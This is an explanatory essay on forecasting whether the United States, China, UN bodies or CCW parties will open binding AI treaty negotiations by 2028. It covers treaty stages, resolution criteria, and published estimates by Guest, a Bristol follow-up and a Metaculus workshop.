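# Forecasting whether governments will begin serious negotiations toward a binding AI treaty

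## How states move from first talks to treaty negotiations

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) range from joint statements, which governments can drop at will, to binding treaties. A binding treaty is a written agreement between states that creates obligations under international law, whatever its title. Governments can talk about AI for years without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. The forecasting problem is to estimate how likely they are to agree by a given date.

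Governments can discuss AI without negotiating a treaty, as two events in September 2026 show. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In the same week, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, as Garekar reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). Neither move opened treaty talks. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which both describe the purpose as "to exchange views" on risks and benefits and do not mention a text to negotiate. Singapore cannot commit other states to drafting the convention it proposed.

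### The stages, and who controls them

A multilateral treaty typically passes through seven stages: a first step, preparatory talks, a negotiating mandate, negotiation, signature, ratification and entry into force. Two governments negotiating a bilateral treaty may merge or skip some of these stages.

A first step is any official move short of treaty talks, such as a dialogue, a joint statement, an incident hotline or a proposal for a convention. A president or minister can take one easily, without asking many people. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the US-China exchange on AI that China's commerce ministry reported in September 2026 took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations, in a round that also dealt with tariff reductions.

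In preparatory talks, diplomats and technical experts work out whether a treaty is needed, what it should cover and where to negotiate it. These talks can last a long time because each meeting can schedule the next. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years.

The negotiating mandate is the formal decision by states to begin negotiating the text of a binding agreement. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes one that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru drafted for the CCW in October 2026. It called for fifteen negotiating days in 2027 and fifteen more in 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of that time. Seven countries had wanted twenty-five days and a draft in 2027.

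On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the CCW failed to authorise treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so a single determined objector can block a decision, and the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed this one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 developing "an international instrument", and that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Negotiations were blocked even though, by a campaign group's count, 98 states supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. Three weeks before the decision, 163 countries had voted for a resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad backing for controls on AI weapons.

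So the rules of the forum can matter more than the number of supporters. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and a large majority there could adopt a mandate over the objections of the same military powers. But the objectors may then stay away, leaving the negotiation without the states whose conduct most needs to change. When only two governments are involved, there is no vote and their leaders decide. In the United States, the Supreme Court has held that the president alone has the power to negotiate treaties, and presidents since Washington's time have generally done so without first asking the Senate's advice.

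Once a mandate exists, governments appoint negotiators. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* describes their customary credential, "full powers", as a document naming the people who may represent a state in negotiating a treaty or consenting to it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do not need one. The term "serious negotiations" refers to this stage, in which authorised negotiators hold formal talks with the declared aim of producing a binding text. The stage ends when the participants adopt a text. An international conference does this by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless they choose another rule by the same majority. An international organisation usually adopts a treaty negotiated within it through a resolution of one of its representative bodies.

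States can then sign the treaty, sometimes after a delay. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention on cargo documents on 15 December 2025, and the United Nations scheduled it to open for signature in Accra in the second half of 2026. If a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not yet bind a state to its terms, but it does oblige the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

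By ratifying a treaty, a state consents to be bound by it. The interval between signature and ratification gives the state time to win approval at home. In the United States, this requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties. Ratification can take decades. The United States ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988, forty years after its adoption, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights twenty-six years after its adoption.

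A treaty enters into force once it meets the conditions written into it, commonly a minimum number of ratifications and sometimes the participation of particular states. The treaty on marine life in the high seas met its conditions in September 2025, but other treaties take much longer. A 1986 convention on treaties with international organisations had still not entered into force when the UN published its guide in 1999.

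Treaty processes therefore tend to stall either before the mandate, when a few powerful states can withhold agreement, or at ratification, when legislatures can refuse approval. Only the first directly affects whether negotiations begin, but ratification also has an indirect effect, because a president who expects the Senate to reject a treaty has less reason to start negotiating one.

### Treaties, political commitments and executive agreements

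A document is legally binding if the parties intended it to create legal rights and duties, and its title is a poor guide to whether they did. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is a statement of aspirations. The United Nations acknowledges that the parties' intention can be difficult to determine.

An agreement that the parties do not intend to be legally binding is a political commitment, though it may still influence how states behave. The standard example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 states made non-binding commitments on borders, human rights and military confidence-building. A joint US-Chinese statement of principles on AI would most likely be a political commitment too, even if it were signed at a formal ceremony.

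American law uses "treaty" more narrowly than international law does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023), a treaty in domestic usage is an agreement made with the Senate's advice and consent. An executive agreement is one the president concludes without that consent, but it still binds the United States under international law. The president's authority to conclude one may come from legislation passed by both houses, as with the North American Free Trade Agreement, from an earlier treaty, or from the president's own constitutional powers, as with the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. More than 90% of the international agreements the United States makes are executive agreements.

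An AI deal could therefore be a binding treaty in the international sense without the votes of sixty-seven senators. It is less clear how far a president could use this route. Presidents have usually sent arms control agreements to the Senate, and a 1961 statute, as amended, generally forbids the executive to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way unless a treaty or further legislation allows it. The legislative route has a precedent in the 1972 interim strategic arms agreement with the Soviet Union, which Congress approved by an ordinary act as a five-year stopgap while the two sides worked on something permanent. It is unclear whether a cap on training AI systems would count as a limit on armaments. The State Department's criteria for choosing between the two forms include past practice, the preference of Congress, and how far the agreement involves "commitments or risks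 affecting the nation as a whole". Strict limits on advanced AI would meet the last criterion to a high degree, which is a reason to seek Senate approval.

### Three kinds of AI agreement

People who speak of "an AI treaty" may have quite different documents in mind, and the chance of negotiations differs for each.

The most demanding proposals would limit the development of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft of such a treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its governing council. The coalition would prohibit training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and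 would have to approve and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. By the draft's estimates, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already public in 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, four times the proposed limit.

Much of the draft concerns verification, or how each party checks that the others comply. States would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these high-end Nvidia chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also restrict research, since better algorithms could make up for smaller training runs. Scher and colleagues argue that the deal must eventually cover every country. They think a Chinese company might catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone, and that a US-Chinese pause without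 enforcement elsewhere might gain perhaps a couple of years. They also write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. A milder agreement is possible, such as one to share reports of large training runs, but it would still need both the United States and China.

A general framework convention requires less of states at the outset. They first agree on broad aims and institutions, then add protocols with specific obligations. The ozone treaties are the model. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set general objectives, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which built on it, dealt with ozone-depleting substances. Singapore is proposing a similar approach for AI. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) mentions common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution, while in IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks*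 (2026) Balakrishnan says he does not believe in halting AI development. Negotiations on such a proposal are easier to start because a government can join without conceding any particular limit. For the same reason, the start of such talks would be weaker evidence of whether states will accept real constraints.

Rules on autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, are the narrowest subject and have by far the longest diplomatic history. The dispute is partly legal. Russia contends that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, while most governments at the November conference held that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The United States prefers voluntary norms. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes humanitarian law, regretted that the conference had not agreed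 on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". A weapons treaty would not restrict the training of powerful civilian models, so a breakthrough there would be weak evidence about the prospects for limits on advanced AI.

The Council of Europe, a European human-rights organisation, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024 that does not fit these categories. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and China took no part in drafting it.

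### Base rates and conditional probability

A forecast of this kind relies mostly on the base rate, which is how often an event happened in comparable past cases, and on adjusting that rate for the case at hand. Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks, but he finished only five of his last twenty on time. The base rate is 5/20, or 25%, which is a better starting point than his confidence or the quality of his brochure. If this kitchen is small and he has no other work, raising the estimate to 35% may be fair, but 90% would need a very good reason.

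Calculating a base rate is easy, but choosing which past cases to include is harder. A forecaster of AI treaties has to decide which arms control agreements, environmental conventions and failed proposals are similar enough to count. Failed proposals are easy to miss because most of them, unlike existing treaties, never got a name. Leaving them out makes the base rate too high.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Take someone who applies for a job. She has a 20% chance of an interview and, if she gets one, a 25% chance of an offer. There is also a 1% chance of an offer without an interview, say because the manager knows her. Her overall chance is

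0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.058,

or just under 6%. The 25% is a conditional probability, and quoting it as though it were her overall chance would overstate her prospects about fourfold. Forecasts about treaties invite the same slip whenever someone estimates what governments would do after a catastrophe and forgets to multiply by the chance of the catastrophe.

The example also illustrates a second mistake, which is to confuse how often offers follow interviews with how often interviews lead to offers. Her total probability of an offer is 0.058, and 0.050 of that comes from cases where she is interviewed first. About 86% of offers therefore follow an interview, but only 25% of interviews lead to an offer. Treaty negotiations likewise tend to follow some dialogue or proposal, but this doesn't mean that the US-China dialogue is a sign that negotiations are near. To judge that, a forecaster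 needs to know how many of the dialogues and proposals that governments have launched led to negotiations, and how soon.

### Why the start is worth forecasting

Most advocates want a treaty in force, but the opening of talks is also worth forecasting, partly because it is itself a commitment. A government that accepts a mandate says publicly that a binding text is the aim, and it will have to explain itself if it later walks out. The November conference suggests that states take this commitment seriously. The United States and Russia blocked the mandate there, although they could have let it through and relied on the consensus rule to stop any text they disliked.

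States sometimes enter negotiations to slow them down or to avoid blame for refusing, and negotiations that open may produce nothing. These are reasons to give separate probabilities for the start of negotiations and for a treaty entering into force. The chance that negotiations begin by the end of 2028 could be several times the chance that a treaty is in force by then.

The other reason is that every later stage has to wait for negotiations to start, and some of those stages take years even when nobody objects. Delay may also make some limits on advanced AI unachievable. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring could become impossible as AI hardware spreads and its supply chain becomes less concentrated. On the weapons track, the experts have a two-year programme, so under the current timetable states will not choose between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until drafting ends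 in 2028. Any ratifications would come after that.

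## Defining "serious negotiations" so that a forecast can be scored

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated a chance of about 40% that the United States and China would seriously negotiate an agreement to regulate the training of dangerous AI systems. His estimate was conditional on both countries already being very alarmed about AI and a well-staffed campaign pressing for a deal. He counted negotiations as serious only if every party negotiated in good faith and wanted an agreement so strongly that the talks would eventually produce one unless an existential catastrophe or a point of no return came first.

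Nobody could apply this definition on the day talks opened. Good faith and motivation are states of mind, and governments have reasons to misrepresent them. A government playing for time will profess commitment, while one that badly wants a deal may act indifferent to get better terms. The rest of the definition is a prediction about how the talks will end, so nobody can score the forecast until they succeed or fail. If they produce an agreement after six years, observers can say in hindsight that they were serious from the start. If they break down over inspections, then by this definition they were never serious, even if both sides sincerely wanted a deal.

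Under Guest's definition, serious talks always end in agreement, barring catastrophe, so a forecast that they will begin is largely a forecast that they will succeed. Suppose that formal talks have a 10% chance of opening, and that 30% of such talks would reach agreement given enough time and no catastrophe. The chance of formal talks that are serious in his sense is then 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, or 3%. Two forecasters who agree on these numbers could therefore publish 10% and 3% because they define "serious" differently. Guest was more lenient about the form of the agreement, and would have accepted an executive agreement or something even less formal.

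A forecast is easier to score if it depends on what governments do in public, specifically whether authorised negotiators are holding formal talks towards a binding text. This test includes talks that one side entered only to stall, and it misses secret talks until someone reveals them. But two people who read the same documents should usually reach the same answer.

### Official acts that open negotiations

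At the United Nations, the clearest sign that treaty negotiations are starting is a General Assembly resolution that creates a negotiating committee or calls a conference. States usually debate a draft in one of the Assembly's main committees in the autumn, and the full Assembly then votes, often in December. In December 2016, the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to hold a conference the next year to negotiate a legally binding ban on nuclear weapons. That resolution plainly opened treaty negotiations, although no nuclear-armed state attended them.

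A General Assembly resolution should count only if it tells a body to produce a binding text, rather than to study whether one is needed. In 2018, for example, the Assembly set up a working group to consider gaps in environmental law and whether a new international instrument was feasible. The group could have recommended a treaty conference, but the process ended in a political declaration.

Unlike an Assembly resolution, a CCW mandate needs consensus. It exists once the chair puts the decision to the meeting and no state objects, and the final report records the wording. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a seven-country proposal for a draft protocol in 2027, which would have been an explicit mandate. The proposal specified no prohibitions, so a mandate can settle the legal form of a text while leaving its content open. The word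 "protocol" matters because the CCW is a framework treaty whose five existing protocols contain the rules on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. A CCW mandate would be more informative than an Assembly resolution because it would mean that neither the United States nor Russia had been willing to block it.

American diplomats need permission to negotiate or conclude a binding agreement, which they get through the State Department's Circular 175 procedure. The office in charge sends the secretary of state, or an official with delegated power, a memorandum describing the proposed agreement and a legal opinion on the government's authority to make it. The secretary can authorise negotiation, conclusion or both. Non-binding texts do not need this permission, so granting it would be strong evidence that the government wanted a binding agreement. A leaked or announced authorisation could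 therefore support a yes, but the department seldom publishes these memoranda, so the lack of a public one would be very weak evidence for a no.

Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) sets out how the EU negotiates treaties. The Commission usually recommends negotiations, and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopts a decision authorising them and naming the EU's negotiator. The Council can add instructions and appoint a committee that the negotiator must consult. These decisions are often public, but they can come after talks have begun. In November 2022, the Council authorised the EU's part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention, but the drafting committee had been meeting since April.

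The European Parliament votes near the end of the same procedure. According to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it approved that convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The article describes the vote as consent to the EU's signature, although the EU had signed in September 2024 and had only ratification left. Someone scoring a forecast from headlines could easily mistake a late stage of a treaty for an early one.

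Two governments can start negotiations without a resolution, so the best marker is a joint announcement that names the negotiators and the date of the first session. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev came close to this on 1 April 2009, when they announced negotiations on "a new, comprehensive, legally binding agreement" to replace an expiring treaty on strategic nuclear arms. They told their negotiators to report progress by July. The chief negotiators met in Rome later in April, and the first full round took place in Moscow in May. Few people would dispute that a similar announcement about AI marked the start of serious negotiations.

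### The AI treaty that already exists

The question "Will governments begin negotiating a binding AI treaty?" is too loose, because governments began negotiating one in 2022. The Council of Europe describes the result, its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) reports that the Council's 46 member states negotiated it with the European Union and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024.

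The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Eunews (2024) lists ten signatories that day, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, and Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026. "Will the United States sign a binding AI treaty?" is therefore another question that has already been answered.

Ratification has gone much more slowly. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and in late October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no other ratifications. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. The convention then enters into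 force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last of the four ratified in December 2026, it would enter into force in April 2027.

Some published accounts misreport the convention's status. An August 2025 update to Werner's article gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force, after ratifications by countries including the United Kingdom, France and Norway. The Dutch database lists Britain and Norway as having only signed, and has no separate entry for France. A Council of Europe leaflet counts "all G7 members" among the signatories, which is true only if the EU's signature also counts for France, Germany and Italy. Anyone scoring a question about signatures or ratifications should use the official treaty record and decide beforehand whether the EU stands in for its members.

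Requiring China to take part mostly avoids the trap, since China did not help to draft the convention. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks whether both the United States and China will sign such a treaty by various dates. But countries from anywhere in the world can join the convention once it is in force. If China joined, forecasters could disagree about whether a human-rights convention that covers activities throughout the life of an AI system "controls or monitors" development. The question is also about signing a treaty, which may happen years after talks begin.

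### Rules for the three questions

Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026), a prediction-market question that an automated system generated from research papers, has much fuller rules. The governments must commit to a specific benchmark or evaluation framework, so a vague promise to work toward safety does not count. The rules list which officials can endorse the document and which government websites can confirm it, and they allow two major news agencies to settle a dispute. They also accept near-identical statements that the two governments publish within 24 hours of each other, which is sensible because Washington and Beijing often issue separate accounts of the same meeting. The list of eligible officials covers ministers and their deputies but does not mention presidents, so a document that only the two presidents had signed might be disputed.

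Three questions cover the main ways in which binding negotiations on AI might start by the end of 2028:

- **The US-China question:** Will the United States and China both take part, by 31 December 2028, in serious negotiations on limiting or overseeing advanced AI?
- **The UN question:** Will the UN General Assembly or another UN body adopt, by 31 December 2028, a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement on AI in general?
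- **The weapons question:** Will states adopt, by 31 December 2028, a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons?

| | US-China question | UN question | Weapons question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Both governments, through authorised negotiators. Other states may join. Attending as an observer does not count. | Any UN organ or specialised agency with the power to open treaty talks. No particular state has to vote yes or attend. | The CCW, a UN body, or at least 40 states acting together. No particular state has to take part. |
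| Subject | Duties to limit the development or release of advanced general-purpose AI, or to let others monitor it. | AI across many uses. A convention on AI safety counts; one confined to a single sector does not. | Weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. |
| Bindingness | Both governments declare that they want a text binding under international law, whatever its title. | The mandate is for a treaty, convention, protocol or other legally binding text. | The mandate is for a treaty, convention, protocol or other legally binding text. |
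| Deciding event | The first formal negotiating session. | Adoption of the mandate. | Adoption of the mandate. |

The US-China question requires a negotiating session to take place, while the other two require only a decision to negotiate. In a large forum, adopting a mandate is a separate, public step, and the first session can come much later. The General Assembly decided in December 2019 to create a committee to draft a cybercrime convention, but the committee's first negotiating session did not open until February 2022, partly because of the pandemic. Two governments may never adopt a separate mandate, so their first session is a more reliable event to forecast.

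States could also adopt a binding text without first agreeing on a negotiating mandate. If CCW experts finished a text in 2028 and the parties adopted it at once as a binding protocol, a literal reader might answer no to the weapons question because nobody had authorised negotiations. To avoid that absurd result, both the UN and weapons questions count adoption of a binding text as a yes.

The forty-state threshold applies to a weapons treaty negotiated outside existing institutions. In Oslo in 2007, 46 states committed to concluding a treaty on cluster munitions by 2008. Forty is somewhat arbitrary, but it is high enough to exclude a declaration by a few like-minded governments. The states must also commit to negotiating a binding text themselves, since calling on others to negotiate one is only a first step.

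Trade talks need a separate rule because the United States and China have already discussed AI in their trade consultations. A trade negotiation counts for the US-China question only if both governments say it is meant to produce binding duties on the development, release or monitoring of advanced AI. Talks limited to tariffs and chip sales do not count.

One event could resolve two of the questions as yes. Suppose the General Assembly opened negotiations on a convention like the one Singapore has proposed, and American and Chinese negotiators came to the first session. The UN question would resolve yes. The US-China question would also resolve yes if the mandate covered duties such as compulsory testing of advanced models, but not if it covered only shared aims and a secretariat. Because of this overlap, adding the three probabilities would overstate the chance of at least one yes.

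An event counts only if it happens after 5 December 2026 and by midnight local time on 31 December 2028. Evidence may emerge until 31 March 2029, so secret talks held in 2028 can count if they become public by then. If sufficient evidence has not appeared by that date, the answer is no.

The judge first checks UN documents, the CCW's final reports, and official statements from the White House, the State Department and China's foreign ministry. If these don't settle the question, independent confirmation by two of Reuters, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse is enough. The US-China question, however, resolves as no if either government openly denies that it seeks a binding text. Three international lawyers, named when the question opens, decide any remaining dispute by majority vote.

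### Four borderline cases

An incident hotline, such as the channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026, does not count for the US-China question, because a means of talking in an emergency neither limits advanced AI nor lets anyone monitor it. Governments can set up a hotline through a formal agreement, as Washington and Moscow did in 1963, but a hotline would not count even if authorised officials negotiated a binding text for it. A binding duty to report large training runs to the other side would count. A duty to warn of accidents is a closer case, but it does not count because it applies only after something has gone wrong.

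The second case is a leaders' statement. If the two presidents declared that humans must stay in control of AI, they would be making a political commitment, with no further text to negotiate. A statement like the one by Obama and Medvedev would be much more significant, since it would commit both governments to negotiating a binding text. Even then, the US-China question would resolve yes only when the negotiators held their first formal session, and the answer would remain no if the relationship soured before they met.

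A mandate to "elaborate" an accord is the hardest of the four to score, because diplomats use the verb in two ways. The General Assembly set up its cybercrime committee "to elaborate a comprehensive international convention", which meant negotiating a treaty. In the CCW the verb has meant much less. In 2021 the parties asked their experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (CCW, 2022), a mandate that Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons, called ambiguous. In 2023 the parties moved a little closer to a text by asking for "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in CCW, 2025), but they left the instrument's legal nature open.

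A mandate can use the word "negotiate" without committing governments to a treaty, as when the CCW parties told their experts in 2007 to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions. Whatever verb it uses, a mandate counts if the experts have to produce a convention, a protocol or a legally binding instrument, but not if they have to produce measures, elements, a proposal or an instrument of unspecified status.

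By this rule, the CCW's decision of November 2026 would not count even if it had come after the opening date, because it left the legal status of the "instrument" open. Someone judging a looser question, about whether "treaty talks" had begun, could easily have scored it wrongly, because they could have cited any of three accurate accounts. Jurist reported a failure to adopt a treaty mandate. The Swiss foreign ministry, in a release reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, welcomed "a mandate to begin drafting an instrument". The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that countries had opened a path towards an agreement.

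The answer to the weapons question could change during 2028 if the parties decide to turn the experts' draft into a binding protocol. If the drafting runs a few weeks late, that decision could come after the deadline, and the answer would then be no.

An executive agreement counts because it is binding under international law. If American and Chinese negotiators held a formal session on an executive agreement to report large training runs, the answer to the US-China question would be yes. A judge who used the narrower American meaning of "treaty" would wrongly say no. Officials may speak of a "framework" or an "arrangement" without saying whether it will be binding. The answer stays no until both governments make clear that it will be. Federal law requires the secretary of state to report concluded international agreements to Congress. That report could settle the question later, but only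 if the talks finished early enough for it to appear by March 2029.

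## What forecasters have estimated so far

Most published forecasts about an AI treaty are about whether it will be signed or what its terms will be, and few are about whether talks will begin. Guest's 2023 estimate is an exception, and he published his reasoning, so readers can check each step. Forecasting sites and expert panels have since produced estimates, often from more people, but on slightly different questions. Those estimates need to be adjusted for that difference before they can be used to judge whether talks will begin.

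### Guest's calculation

Guest had in mind an agreement much more demanding than anything the US-China question requires. The United States and China would ban training runs likely to produce powerful misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Governments would identify dangerous runs by proxies such as their size, check compliance through mechanisms built into chips and on-site inspections, and perhaps keep chips from countries outside the agreement.

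Guest thought governments would accept such burdens only after a "risk awareness moment", his term for the point after which concern about extreme AI risk makes extreme countermeasures politically possible, though not inevitable. He thought it about 90% likely that the agreement would require such a moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and about 60% likely that it would require one among the public in at least one. A single alarmed government might be enough, because it could offer the other government concessions on unrelated matters. But Guest expected the same accidents and publications to alarm both countries at about the same time, so he made his forecast conditional on elites and the public in both countries becoming alarmed.

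He also assumed a determined campaign, with at least ten full-time specialists working mainly on securing the agreement. The whole AI governance field he had in mind employed about a hundred people at the time. Its members would also accept some damage to the field's reputation, on the scale of what backers of the Slaughterbots campaign against autonomous weapons suffered. Some officials in Washington had found that campaign sensationalist.

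Guest compared four routes to an agreement. He thought it about 50% likely that the easiest was a two-step route, in which the United States and its main allies first agree informally on what they want and then negotiate with China as a bloc. He gave about 30% to talks between the United States and China alone. He preferred the two-step route mainly because he thought China would not want a deal that left out American allies capable of building advanced AI, such as Britain.

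He put the chance of the first step at 60%. Under his assumptions, people in power already accept that the risks are extreme, and the agreement would be a good way to reduce them. But the allies might not trust China to comply. They might also resent intrusive inspections, want the benefits of the training runs they would be giving up, or prefer not to be constrained.

He gave the second step, serious negotiations between the bloc and China, a 70% chance if the first had succeeded. By then many of the obstacles would be gone, because the United States would already have accepted the idea of a deal with China. The main danger left was a bargaining failure, for example if one side refused adequate verification. The combined chance is therefore

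0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42,

which Guest reported as about 40%.

Guest's multiplication is correct, but he acknowledged that both inputs come from introspection. He looked hard for data on how often proposed international agreements are made and found none, so no base rate supports either number. Someone else might choose 40% and 50%, which give 20%, or 80% and 90%, which give 72%. Guest noted that multiplying probability distributions would have been better than multiplying single figures.

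The calculation also includes only one route to negotiations. The United States might negotiate with China without first agreeing on a position with its allies. If there were a 15% chance of this when the allies failed to agree, it would add 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06, raising the total to 48%.

Guest counts talks as "serious" only if they succeed, so the chance that formal talks open must be higher than 42%. On the two-step route, talks with China begin only after the allies have agreed, which has a 60% chance. Under Guest's assumptions, then, this route has a 42% to 60% chance of leading to formal talks.

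These corrections are small compared with the effect of the assumptions. If there were a 30% chance that all the assumptions held by a given date, Guest's route would contribute only about 13 percentage points to the chance of talks.

### His estimate of the time to signature

Guest separately estimated how long an agreement would take once both countries were alarmed. He did find historical data for this estimate. He took the average duration in each of five groups of past agreements and weighted those averages by how relevant he thought each group was.

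| Group of past agreements | Weight | Mean duration | What the duration covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow, such as New START | 10% | 3.4 years | Start of formal talks to signature |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons: SALT I, the INF Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 20% | 3.9 years | Start of formal talks to signature |
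| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years | A country's entry into the NPT to the start of its safeguards agreement |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years | First written proposal to signature |

The weighted average is

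(0.10 × 3.4) + (0.20 × 3.9) + (0.20 × 9.4) + (0.20 × 2.9) + (0.30 × 3.2) = 4.54 years.

Safeguards agreements, which let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect a country's nuclear facilities, raise this result substantially. They have 20% of the weight but contribute 1.88 of the 4.54 years. Without them, the result would be about 3.3 years (the remaining 2.66 years divided by the remaining weight of 0.80).

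There are good reasons to leave out the safeguards agreements. A country negotiating one has already joined the main treaty, so the delay comes after the decision that matters most for an AI forecast. The delay is also measured to the agreement's entry into force, not just to its signature. But inspections would be among the hardest parts of an AI deal, and the safeguards group is the only one of the five made up entirely of inspection agreements. A forecaster who leaves it out should add back some time for verification.

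Guest described 4.5 years as the time from the start of formal negotiations to signature, but that is true only of the two nuclear arms groups, which have 30% of the weight. The times for the multilateral groups start earlier, at the first written proposal. Some agreements, such as SALT I, also appear in more than one group, which makes the data look less varied than they are. Every group includes only agreements that governments completed, so the average leaves out talks that collapsed and proposals that failed.

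Guest then adjusted for the circumstances of AI. Frightened leaders would probably hurry, language models might help negotiators find compromises, and specialists could do preparatory work. But AI is somewhat harder to verify than many of the weapons in his sample, and international agreements seem to have become rarer since the Cold War. His final estimate was about four years from the risk awareness moment to signature, with a 90% range of two to eight years.

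The US-China question depends on a much shorter part of that period. Guest expected governments to begin negotiating within months of becoming alarmed, so on his account a shock in early 2028 could lead to a first session that year. For a treaty to be signed by 2030, the shock would usually have to come by about 2026.

### The Bristol follow-up

Guest did not estimate how likely a risk awareness moment was. A follow-up from the Bristol AI Safety Centre, also written in 2023, tried to do so for policy elites. It put the chance that American elites were already having such a moment at 44%, with a range of 35% to 53%. For China, its summary gives 54% and its main text 57%, with a range of 45% to 68%. The follow-up does not explain this difference, which is small compared with the range.

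The evidence was mixed. AI company leaders had voiced concern before the US Congress, and China had regulated harms from algorithms. But the United States showed little political will for extreme precautions, and China had strong incentives to compete. Such evidence is hard to turn into a percentage, because a government can hold hearings or regulate algorithms without being willing to accept extreme measures. There is also no agreed test for whether a risk awareness moment has happened.

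The follow-up also considered a world in which the moment was still two or three years away. It estimated a 60% chance of one by 2026 in that case, as more people who knew about AI risk entered government and further incidents drew attention to it. If the 60% applies only when no moment had yet occurred, the American total by 2026 is 0.44 + (0.56 × 0.60) = 0.78, or 78%. That is 18 percentage points higher than if the 60% is the overall figure.

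Guest's 42% estimate was conditional on alarm in both countries. Given these estimates of 44% for the United States and 57% for China, the chance of that in 2023 was about 25% if the two were independent, and at most 44% if they were closely linked. Multiplying by 42% gives a range of 11% to 18%. That is too high for Guest's own scenario, which also included the campaign and an alarmed public, though governments might also reach talks in ways that neither forecast considered. The follow-up left out public alarm because of disputes about how far public opinion shapes American policy and because China had little polling on AI risk.

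The follow-up's best-known figure, "at least 40%", is easy to confuse with Guest's. It is the chance that there would be enough time to put the agreement into practice before it stopped being useful, not the chance that governments would do so. The estimate uses Guest's four years, although the follow-up's own first guess was that alarmed governments would need only one or two. It also relies on a literature review that gave a median date of 2045 for AI that transforms the world economy, so a forecaster who expects such AI much sooner should put the chance lower.

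### Metaculus forecasts

In the same year, Metaculus ran a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. About 20 professional forecasters and subject experts took part, and five or six of them answered a typical question. Their median estimate was a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring mutual transparency over large training runs. This is close to the US-China question, because requiring transparency lets the other side monitor development.

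Workshop participants gave a 15% chance that governments would require reporting of large training runs by 2026, but in October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring it. One miss doesn't discredit the panel, since events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven.

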